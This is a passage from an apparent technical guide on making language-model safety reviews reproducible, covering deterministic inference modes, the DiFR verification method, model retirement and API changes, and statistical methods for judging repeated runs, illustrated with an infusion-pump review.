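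More recent measurements with large models show a larger slowdown. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut the number of tokens produced per second by up to 74%. On a shared server, one request that needs deterministic output can also slow the others. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

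Both papers propose faster methods. *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a calculation of fixed size, and goes back if the check fails. *CoRun* keeps most of the fast kernels but runs them on batches of a fixed size. It processes each prompt alone, then fills the batch with dummy entries up to a set number, 256 in the tests. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it is a poor choice when few requests are running, because most of the computation then goes to dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the output is deterministic, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per answer, though the test required both the text and the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly.

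These slowdowns matter to a provider with many customers, but much less to a manufacturer running one safety review. If throughput falls by 74%, a 19-minute review takes about 73 minutes.

A bigger concern for the manufacturer is whether the mode works with its model and equipment. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta in November 2026. The feature used to require an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or later, but it now covers NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and some AMD and Intel processors. The page lists the models that the developers have tested and states that the guarantee doesn't yet extend to certain models split across several GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives instructions for mixture-of-experts models, which SGLang's mode did not support at launch. Users of that mode can't reuse stored results if they choose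 the FlashInfer attention kernel.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested recent versions of both programs on one H200 GPU. They compared the model's raw token scores, bit for bit, in 784 pairs of calculations that should match. The calculations in each pair differed in batch size, how the program split the prompt, whether the model was reading or generating the text, or whether the program reused stored results. The table shows the total number of matches for each set-up. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative versions of the attention kernel.

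| Program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, matches out of 784 | Gemma 3 4B, matches out of 784 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Three of the four deterministic set-ups worked perfectly for Llama, and none did for Gemma. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so a user who kept to the list would have avoided the failures in vLLM. The failures arise partly because some of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the way the FlashAttention 3 kernel handles this restriction depends on the longest text in the batch. This test is stricter than comparing the text, because a mismatch in scores doesn't always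 change a token. Still, SGLang's description of its mode as "fully deterministic" is too broad.

Vosti, the team's own serving program, comes with machine-checked proofs that none of these variations can change the scores, provided the compiler and a few other parts work correctly. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on a single GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which excludes many of the largest open-weight models.

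### DiFR: checking the model when the bits don't match

None of these modes guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU. An assessor with different hardware can use Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, to check whether a stated model produced a text. This check does not require reproducing the text exactly.

The assessor feeds the recorded text into their own copy of the model, without generating a new text, and checks at each position which token the copy would have produced next, given the recorded tokens before it. One mismatch therefore doesn't spoil the comparison at later positions, as it would in a rerun.

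Above temperature zero, the assessor also needs the seed. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number g_i to each token's score z_i and taking the highest total, z_i + T·g_i, where T is the temperature. This gives each token the same chance as a draw from the usual probabilities. With the same seed, the assessor has the same random numbers. If the recorded token is *t* and the assessor's copy would have chosen *v*, the gap between them is

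δ = (z_v + T·g_v) − (z_t + T·g_t)

The gap is zero when the tokens agree. Rounding differences cause a few small gaps where two tokens were nearly tied, but a different model or seed causes more gaps and larger ones. The assessor caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be correct.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. When the provider followed the stated set-up, more than 98% of the tokens matched. A provider might secretly compress the weights from 16 bits to 4 to save money, and Token-DiFR detected this almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect compression of the stored intermediate results.

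Changing the GPU made little difference for two of the models. For the third, a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary differences between GPUs were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But the provider has to save those numbers during the run, and comparing them doesn't show whether the provider sampled the tokens honestly.

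DiFR requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. The assessor must also know how the provider samples. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for the main model to check. At temperature zero nobody needs a seed, so customers can spot-check a provider that serves an open-weight model. A dishonest provider could pass these checks by using the right model only for temperature-zero requests.

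The team tried such a spot check in November 2025 on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. One company's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and another's was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that the set-up differs in some way, but not that the model is worse.

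For the pump review, DiFR could provide evidence that the run record names the right model. A one-sentence all-clear is too short for the test, so the manufacturer would need to keep everything the model wrote about the 400 requirements. A small edit, such as changing "permits" to "prevents" in one verdict, would hardly change an average over 10,000 tokens, so the assessor should also look at the largest gaps and compare the text with its recorded hash. A run that an engineer had picked from ten would still pass, since the stated model did produce it.

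### A procedure for users who control the hardware

Suppose the pump's manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs and wants an exact rerun to be possible later. It should fix the following before the review:

1. Model files. Store the weights, the prompt template and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and record their hashes.
2. Machine. Record the type and number of GPUs and the driver version. Use a single GPU if the model fits on one, because splitting a model across GPUs adds another source of variation.
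3. Serving software. Keep a complete copy of the installation, since a list of version numbers may not be enough to rebuild it. Choose a model that the developers have tested, switch on the deterministic mode, and record the number format. Name the attention kernel explicitly, because SGLang otherwise picks one to suit the GPU.
4. Sampling. Set the temperature and give each request its own recorded seed, even at temperature zero, in case someone later changes the temperature.
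5. Outside information. If the reviewer is an agent, supply the stored tool results during the rerun instead of repeating the searches.

If no deterministic mode supports the model, the manufacturer can send one request at a time and turn off the reuse of stored results. SGLang describes the resulting output as "mostly deterministic". Using FP32 should make the remaining differences rarer.

The next step is to test the set-up under conditions that differ from the original run. The test suite that LMSYS published with SGLang's deterministic mode is a good template. It runs the same prompt in batches of different sizes, then mixes short and long prompts, then uses prompts that share openings of different lengths. In 50 trials in normal mode, one prompt in the last test produced 18 different outputs, but in deterministic mode every prompt produced only one. The manufacturer should use its own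 prompts and let the model write full-length answers. It should also repeat the tests after restarting the server and, if possible, on a second machine of the same type.

Comparing token probabilities as well as text can reveal differences between runs earlier, because the probabilities can change long before a token does. Fifty matching runs don't prove that the next will match. If 6% of runs differed, fifty in a row would still match about one time in twenty.

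When outputs do differ, the conditions under which they differ suggest the cause:

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Runs match when the server is idle but not when it is busy | The deterministic mode is off, or does not fully support this model or attention kernel |
| Runs match at temperature zero but not above it | The program isn't applying the seed to each request |
| The first run after a restart differs from later ones | Reusing stored results changes the order of additions |
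| Runs match on one machine but not on another | The GPU type, driver or software version differs |
| Runs differ on an idle server with reuse turned off | A kernel adds in a varying order, or the software has a bug |
| An agent's runs differ from the first tool result onwards | The source of the information has changed, not the model's calculation |

The candidate probabilities at the first token that differs also help identify the cause. If the top two candidates were nearly tied, rounding is the likely cause. If one had a probability of 0.99, rounding almost certainly isn't the cause, and the manufacturer should look for a different prompt, template or set of weights, or a bug.

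Sometimes a mismatch between runs has several plausible explanations. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the developer monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares output with and without speculative decoding, with batch invariance switched on. The two outputs should have been identical, but the test sometimes failed on L4 GPUs, though it passed on other hardware. The developers first suspected, among other causes, a bug in the scheduling code and a failure of batch invariance. A user who sees this pattern can turn off speculative decoding and test again, then try another type of GPU.

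An exact match confirms that the recorded set-up produces the recorded text, but it adds no information about whether the text is right. If a rerun doesn't match, the manufacturer should keep both outputs and read them before looking for the technical cause, because the second may contain an objection to requirement 212.

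## What to do when the model changes or is withdrawn

A rerun is possible only while somebody still has the model, even if every other condition is perfectly controlled. Companies must keep many safety records for years after a product leaves the market, but providers often withdraw hosted models within two years of launch.

### Records outlast hosted models

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of an infusion pump must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after putting the last unit on the market. For implants, the period is 15 years. EU manufacturing rules require medicine makers to keep a batch's records for five years after its certification or one year after it expires, whichever is longer.

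Hosted models don't last nearly that long. Claude Opus 4.5 launched on 24 November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company notified developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. That gives Opus 4.5 a service life of just under 14 months and its users 60 days' notice, the minimum Anthropic promises for publicly released models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to its *Changelog*, and will shut it down on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months.

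| Model | Launch | Notice | Retirement | Time in service | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 14 months | 60 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |

OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but GPT-4.1 got only three.

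Suppose the pump's manufacturer ran its review on Opus 4.5 in October 2026 and sells the pump from mid-2027 to 2032. It has to keep the documentation until 2042. The model will be withdrawn months before the first pump reaches a hospital, and an investigator could want to rerun the review 15 years after the withdrawal.

Other companies' cloud platforms sometimes offer the same model and set their own retirement dates, so they are worth checking before giving up on a rerun. Customising a model does not keep it available, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models (those a customer has trained further) along with the model they came from.

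Providers also withdraw the tools around a model. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts, which let customers refer to a saved prompt by an identifier, for shutdown on 30 November 2026. After the shutdown, a run record that contained only the identifier could no longer be used to look up the prompt.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can also change while it is still in service. In the simplest case, the provider redirects an existing name to a different version. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026, for at least the sixth time that year. Users can expect this when a name includes "latest", but OpenAI also moved "gpt-realtime-mini" to a newer snapshot in January. Anthropic, however, treats "claude-opus-5" as a fixed name, although it has no date either. Users therefore have to check each provider's rules.

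Pinning a snapshot (requesting it by its exact name) prevents a switch to a different snapshot, but the provider can still change the software around the weights. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. In February, it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing the weights. Even a speed improvement like this can change an output, because the faster service may add numbers in a different order.

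Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November 2026 announce that text from three existing models carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as AI-generated. On one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing if the user changes the sampling settings, which suggests that it works by influencing the choice of tokens. If so, the same weights may now produce different text from the same prompt.

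### Controls that users have lost

Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic's models, including current ones such as Opus 5, have rejected any request that changes the temperature from its default. They also reject changes to top_p and top_k, which restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Prompting can make answers more uniform in style, but it can't turn off random sampling.

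Older models still accept these settings, but only through older versions of Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model. The version released on 21 October 2026 removed the settings for every model, and Anthropic's latest software libraries use that version by default. An assessor who installs those libraries and tries to repeat a temperature-zero review on Opus 4.5 will get an error, even though the model is available until January. The run record therefore needs to include the API version as well.

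OpenAI has made similar changes. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature or top_p. It also no longer returns token probabilities, so users can't see whether a verdict rested on a near-tie between two tokens. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users of the GPT-6 family have to remove all these settings unless they turn off the model's reasoning, the working it does before it answers. Users can turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even where they can, reasoning matters more than control of the temperature in a review that has to spot dangerous combinations of requirements.

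Setting a seed never guaranteed the same output. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's documentation for its older interface, describes the seed as a test feature and promises only a "best effort". A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated there and doesn't offer it in the newer Responses interface. This is only a user's account, but if it is correct, agents that use GPT-6 Astra to call tools can't set a seed, because the model can call tools only through the newer interface. A reply to the post suggests setting top_p to almost zero instead, so that the model can pick only the most likely token, but GPT-6 Astra rejects that setting too.

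The older interface can also return a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the set-up on OpenAI's servers. If the code changes between two runs, the set-up has changed, but a matching code does not guarantee the same output. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023, since archived) shows this with a program that requests a short news item about a journey to Mars five times, using the same seed and a temperature of zero. All five answers had the same fingerprint, but there were four different texts among them.

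Customers also see less of how a model reached its answer. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, and Opus 5 leaves the reasoning text empty unless the user requests a summary. The pump's manufacturer should request one, although a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

The API returns the model's reasoning in unreadable blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message so the model can continue from them. With some recent models, these blocks work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If another account sends a block from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the API drops it and answers anyway. An outside assessor who replays a recorded conversation could therefore get a run without the earlier reasoning and see no error.

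### An attempt to repeat 18 published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) show that few results can be reproduced even a year or so later. They examined 85 papers that used language models, from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, but only five of those could be run. The team ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that covered 95% of the new results. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

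Some of the gaps were large. One paper reported that models translated 79.9% of programs correctly from Python into other languages, but the new runs gave 46% to 55%. In another, a method for improving summaries of computer code still helped slightly with Java, but with Python and PHP it did worse than the simpler method it was meant to beat. For a safety case, a reversal like that is worse than a shifted percentage because it changes the conclusion.

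A successful reproduction wasn't always reassuring either. In one of the two partly reproduced studies, a model looked for security flaws in code. With one set of instructions, the share of its alarms that were correct ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The published figure of 75.2% fell within that range, but the range was wide enough to include many other figures.

Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with AI. Among the 18 papers, the team recorded these causes, often several for the same paper:

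- missing files, in six papers
- unspecified or conflicting versions of supporting software, in six
- errors in the code, such as file locations that existed only on the original computer, in five
- retired models, in four or five (the published counts differ)
- incomplete instructions, in four
- programs that would not run at all, in two
- programs that could not cope with errors during long runs, in two
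- a withdrawn outside service, in one.

Many of the 67 papers that did not reach this stage had more basic omissions. Of all 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data, and 15 supplied too little to use. Eight did not name the model, and only 29 reported the temperature setting.

A good run record would have prevented most of these failures. Retired models were the only cause specific to commercial AI, and the only one the team describes as impossible to solve. The team could find older versions of software libraries and repair broken code, but it couldn't bring back OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which most of one study depended on.

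Ten of the 18 papers hadn't specified a pinned snapshot in their code, so the team often had to guess which one was used, and a difference in results may simply mean that it guessed wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that pinned snapshots drift, and the team couldn't test OpenAI's promise that they stay stable. Five studies are also too few to estimate a general failure rate, and safety engineers may keep better or worse records than academics.

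### Four ways to prepare

| Remedy | What it allows later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned snapshot of a hosted model | More runs of the same version while the provider offers it | The provider can retire the model or change the software around it |
| Stored open-weight model with its software | Reruns for as long as suitable hardware works | The model may find fewer defects, and someone must maintain the archive |
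| Contract for continued access | Reruns for the agreed period | The provider has to agree, and the customer depends on it to perform |
| Stored responses | Reconstruction for as long as the files last | Nobody can take new samples |

A pinned snapshot is enough for the working life of a project if the test with known defects and the real review both happen before the snapshot is retired, because it keeps the model fixed between them. The manufacturer should check the retirement date before starting. Anthropic currently lists a retirement date of no earlier than 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, one year after its launch.

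Notice periods don't protect against every loss of access. Customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for part of the three weeks after its launch, until Anthropic restored it on 1 July 2026. A project that plans to run its final review in the last week before sign-off should allow for a similar interruption.

Only the stored open-weight model lets the manufacturer make an exact rerun itself in 2042. The manufacturer has to archive the whole set-up, preferably with a working machine. When Angermeir and colleagues checked the supposedly reusable materials of badged papers a year later, half of the papers failed, so the manufacturer should not assume that a stored package will work. Someone outside the project should rebuild the set-up from the archive before sign-off, and again every year or two.

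Being able to rerun a model is not a good reason to choose a worse one. If a hosted model misses 10% of planted defects and an open-weight model misses 30%, a report of no defects from the open-weight model is easier to reproduce but is weaker evidence. The manufacturer could use the hosted model to search for problems, because once a problem is confirmed, the evidence for it no longer depends on the model. It could also run a stored copy of the open-weight model. Angermeir and colleagues similarly suggest comparing commercial models with open ones in case the commercial models are retired. However, the open-weight model can't reproduce the hosted model's reasoning, and both may miss the same defects.

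A contract for continued access is worth pursuing if the hosted model is clearly better and the all-clear matters. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The contract should specify the exact snapshot, settings, API version and end date, and give an independent assessor the right to use the model. It should also require notice of changes to the serving software. Ten years of dedicated capacity for one pump would probably cost far more than a second review by engineers. A cheaper contract might guarantee a few weeks of access after a serious accident, if a provider would agree to it.

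At a minimum, the manufacturer should store the model's responses. A miss rate can't be calculated from a single response, so a manufacturer that hasn't already measured one should do so before the model is retired, by running the known defects and the 400 requirements through it repeatedly and keeping every output. Anthropic's minimum notice period gives the manufacturer 60 days to do this.

### What preserved weights give an auditor

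Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company wants to keep the option of making old models available again.

The retained weights are valuable evidence for an investigator because someone could in principle still run the model. A court or regulator could try to order Anthropic to do so. If the company had deleted the weights, no order or payment would make that possible.

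But the promise does not give an outside auditor the right to use the model. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has not committed to a date. When it retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026, researchers could request continued access, but a pump manufacturer or its assessor may not qualify for that programme.

Anthropic's commitment covers the weights but not the rest of the set-up, including any hidden instructions and safety filters, so it isn't enough to recreate the service. The auditor would also have to trust the company that the restored weights are the ones that ran in 2026. Publishing a hash of each model's weights at launch would help, since an inspector with access could later compare it with the stored files. The commitment is "for at least as long as Anthropic exists", which doesn't guarantee that the weights will be kept until 2042.

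Anthropic also promises to interview each model before retiring it and to preserve a report. The interviews cover the model's development, its use and any preferences it expresses, so an investigator can't learn from them how often the model misses a dangerous requirement.

### When to repeat the analysis

The manufacturer should repeat the analysis after a model change if the safety case relies on the model's judgement and, because of the change, the evidence for that judgement no longer applies to the runs on file.

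Retiring a model does not by itself require a new review. If the manufacturer measured the miss rate on the same snapshot with the same instructions, those measurements still describe the model used to review the requirements. If it never measured the miss rate, it needs a new review by engineers or by a model it can test. Confirmed findings are unaffected in either case.

Four events do require new work:

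1. The model changed between the test with known defects and the review, or partway through the review. The manufacturer should repeat whichever part it can, so that the test and the whole review use the same version.
2. The provider reports a fault that could have affected the input. If the requirements included diagrams, the manufacturer should repeat any review that it ran on GPT-6 Sol between the model's launch on 22 September 2026 and the image fix three days later.
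3. The requirements change after the model has gone. A replacement model needs its own measured miss rate, and it has to check a reworded requirement 212 against the other 399 as well as on its own.
4. Someone confirms a defect that the model passed. The all-clear is then false, and the manufacturer should look for similar misses in every product that it reviewed with the same model and instructions.

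The second event includes faults that the provider describes as small. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed what it called a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images and told customers they didn't need to act. OpenAI couldn't know whether any of those images, such as a wiring diagram, had been used in a safety case.

If the provider only makes the service faster, earlier runs remain valid. But the manufacturer should retest the model on its known defects before the next review, because the old miss rate may not apply to the new set-up.

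## How to judge a conclusion from runs that differ

Repeated runs can support a conclusion even if no two produce the same text. The pump's manufacturer then has to show statistical agreement, meaning that the runs reach the same conclusion within a stated error rate. This is usually the only kind of repetition possible if a hosted model rejects temperature and seed settings.

### Writing the plan before the first run

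The manufacturer should write down five things before it sees any output:

1. What must stay the same. For the pump review, this is the verdict, either an all-clear or an objection to a named requirement. The wording can vary. A run that gives no clear verdict counts as a disagreement, because dropping it could hide an objection.
2. What may differ between runs. Each run should start in a new session, without access to earlier outputs, and with its own seed if the model accepts one. The plan can also include different wordings of the instructions or different orders of the requirements.
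3. The number of runs.
4. The highest acceptable rate of disagreement, and what the manufacturer will do if the runs exceed it.
5. What goes into the file. This should be every run, so that nobody can keep only the favourable ones.

The fourth item matters when every objection turns out to be a false alarm, since one confirmed objection is enough to overturn an all-clear. An all-clear is weak evidence if the reviewer often changes its verdict for no good reason.

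### How many runs are enough

Suppose all n runs give an all-clear. Let d be the true disagreement rate, the chance that any one run would give a different verdict. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n agree is (1 − d)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of d at which this chance is 5%, since a reviewer with a higher rate would produce n matching runs less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − d)^n equal to 0.05 gives

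d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all in agreement | 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Many published studies use three runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models that extract data about exam questions, points out that three runs can show that a model sometimes fails but not how often. For the pump, 59 runs of a 19-minute review would take a computer about 19 hours, or less if they run in parallel.

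If the manufacturer wants to allow one disagreement and still keep the limit below 5%, it needs 93 runs. It has to choose between 59 and 93 runs beforehand, because if it plans 59, sees one disagreement and then continues to 93, a reviewer with a true disagreement rate of 5% will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. In the earlier example of 200 runs with two objections to requirement 212, the upper limit is about 3.1%.

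These limits apply to disagreement between runs, not to error. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* describes four models, now old, that answered 237 exam questions twice. When a model gave the same answer both times, that answer was wrong in 7% to 25% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why ten exact reruns count as one observation

The formula assumes that each run has an independent chance of giving a different result. An exact rerun has no such chance, because it uses the same model, input and seed, and the server always does the same calculation. Ten exact reruns will match whether the reviewer would object with 1% of other seeds or 90%, so they count as one observation, for which the formula gives an upper limit of 95%.

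Ten reruns of the sealed review tool produce ten all-clears. But 3 in 10 runs with other seeds produce an objection to requirement 212, so ten runs with different seeds would produce at least one objection 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10).

Sometimes it isn't obvious how many observations a set of runs contains. Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh (2026), in *ACE*, had three small open-weight models turn failure tables for mechanical parts into bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of a failure on one side and its consequences on the other. Ten runs with ten different seeds, at a temperature of 0.5, gave identical outputs. These count as ten observations if the program used the seeds, but only one if it ignored them. An engineer can raise the temperature to see whether the outputs change. The stability also didn't guarantee accuracy on harder material. When the source was ordinary prose instead of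 a table, all three models invented items or put them in the wrong place.

### How often verdicts change

Models sometimes change their verdicts even on simple checks. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked 112 small argument diagrams, all of them correct. The reviewer wrongly objected to 11, and its verdict changed for 6.2% of the diagrams across three identical calls at a temperature of 0.1.

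In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) tested current agents on a harder judgement. Each dataset contained 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and the agent had to decide whether it could forecast later returns better than a simple average would. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of the datasets. Two runs on the same dataset reached different verdicts 12% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 15% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% with GPT-6.1 Terra.

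The verdicts depended even more on how much evidence the agents required. In 110 datasets that contained no predictor at all, the agents often reported success anyway. Liu then added one sentence, which told them to report success only if they would reject chance at the 5% significance level, allowing for everything they had tried. The false reports almost disappeared, but so did many of the correct ones:

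| Agent | False reports, before and after | Real but weak predictors detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

Under the stricter rule, Sol reported nothing in 94% of the datasets that contained a predictor. Repeated runs of such an agent would agree very well and usually be wrong. A pump reviewer told to object only when certain could behave the same way. The manufacturer should therefore fix the threshold for an objection in the plan and use requirements with planted defects to measure how many defects the reviewer misses at that threshold.

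Background remarks in the instructions can also affect the conclusion. In another of Liu's experiments, Opus reported success in 61% of datasets when told that earlier research had found a real pattern, and in 32% when told that success was very unlikely. The instructions for the pump review should therefore not mention that an earlier review found no problems.

### Lists, numbers and ratings

A list of hazards is harder to compare than a verdict, and its length is a poor measure of agreement. Tetteh and colleagues had their hazard-analysis tool analyse itself under five sets of instructions, with three seeds for each. The full set of instructions produced the most consistent number of unsafe control actions, averaging 97 with a standard deviation of about 2, but the least agreement about which of 29 safety principles appeared in the analysis. Its Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, compared with 0.66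 to 0.82 for the other sets, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Three seeds are too few to rank the five sets with confidence, but the result is a good reason to compare the contents of lists instead of counting entries.

For the pump, the manufacturer should record how many runs each hazard appeared in and have an engineer look at every hazard, including those that appeared in only one run. The manufacturer should also check whether later runs still add new hazards. If the last five of twenty runs add none, the reviewer has probably listed nearly everything it can find with those instructions, although the pump may have other hazards.

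Numerical results need a tolerance, such as 5% either side of a middle value, and reviewers should check how the results are spread before averaging them. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write programs to calculate each department's reappointment rate and test whether it was related to the number of appointments. Each model made ten attempts at every combination of two prompt styles and four temperatures, for a total of 480 attempts.

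Runs with identical settings often gave different results, even at temperature zero. The estimated relationship varied in size and sign. Most of the completed analyses found, as a human analyst did, that it was not statistically significant, but a few could have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The study covers only one task, and the models could not test and correct their programs as agents now do.

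The estimates also fell into clusters. Some programs left out files, and others differed in how they sorted tied records or handled missing department names. An average across such clusters may not match any analysis that someone would defend. It is better to read a run from each cluster and find the choice that separates them. In the pump review, only half the runs might count an extra dose requested by the patient toward the hourly total. The manufacturer should then define "hourly total", begin a new set of runs, and keep the old ones on file.

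When results scatter around a single value, averaging does help. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), combining E answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions cut the variance roughly in proportion to 1/E. The expected squared error of an average of E independent runs is

bias² + variance / E

Averaging more runs reduces random error but not errors that every run repeats. If the reviewer always leaves the patient's extra doses out of the total, the average of 300 runs will leave them out too.

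Averages can also conceal disagreement about individual cases. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) used four models, all now old, to review four existing assurance cases (the broader term for safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability). With four review criteria, three styles of prompt and five runs each, the models produced 960 reviews, each with a rating from 1 (perfect) to 5. Fleiss' kappa for the four models ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so they agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict, even though the average ratings all lay between 2.5 and 3.75. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall in the same grade, but these figures don't support a claim of consensus.

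The comments were more useful than the ratings, because an engineer can check a comment against the safety case but can do very little with an average of 3.2. One of the cases was for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that the case offered no evidence for its claim to have dealt with overinfusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged this too, but also wrongly reported a gap under a second claim that did have evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label. Yu and colleagues don't report how much each model's ratings changed from run to run, so the study gives no measure of repeatability for a single model.

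### Defects that every run misses

Repeated runs help find defects only if they miss different ones. Suppose a single run of the pump reviewer misses 30% of defects. If every run has an independent 0.3 chance of missing each defect, three runs all miss a given defect 2.7% of the time (0.3³).

The same 30% miss rate for a single run could also arise if the reviewer always misses the same 20% of defects, perhaps because its instructions define an overdose too narrowly, and has a 12.5% chance of missing each of the others in each run (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). Three runs together would then still miss 20.2% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), and more runs could not bring that below 20%.

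| | One run misses | All three runs miss | A majority of three misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every miss is independent | 30% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 20% of defects missed every time | 30% | 20.2% | 23.4% |

A majority vote is a bad way to search for defects because it discards any objection that only one run raised, as the last column shows. In Heelan's first experiment, o3 found the known flaw in 8 runs out of 100. At that rate, at least one of three runs would find the flaw 22% of the time, but a majority would find it less than 2% of the time. Voting makes more sense for grades, where nobody has time to check every mark and an error in either direction does similar harm.

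To find out which row of the table is closer to the truth, the manufacturer can run the reviewer repeatedly on planted defects and count the misses for each defect. Three runs are not enough. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which ran agents three times on simulated aircraft emergencies, warns that repeated failures on the same item don't by themselves distinguish a persistent failure from variation between runs. A reviewer that misses a defect 70% of the time has about a one in three chance of missing it three times in a row, but less than a one in a thousand chance of missing it twenty times in a row.

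Evidence from requirements reviews suggests that models often miss the same problems run after run. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic with expert reviewers on two sets of engineering requirements, using 100 runs and five temperatures. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the items without a problem. Models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. Changing the temperature made only a modest difference, and the team concludes that the errors reflect characteristic weaknesses of the models more than random variation. One of the sets had only 13 requirements. The models also had no special tools or training for the task, so a purpose-built reviewer may do better. But if it misses incorrect requirements in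 the same way, most of 59 runs will miss them too.

### What a second model adds

A second model is useful if it misses different defects from the first. If two reviewers each miss a share p of defects, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 30% of defects (p = 0.3) and their misses are unrelated, 9% of defects get past both. That share rises to 30% when their misses always coincide (φ = 1), because the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

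In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. If the correlation were the same in the pump review, two reviewers that each miss 30% would together miss 17%. That reduction is about 60% of what independent reviewers would achieve.

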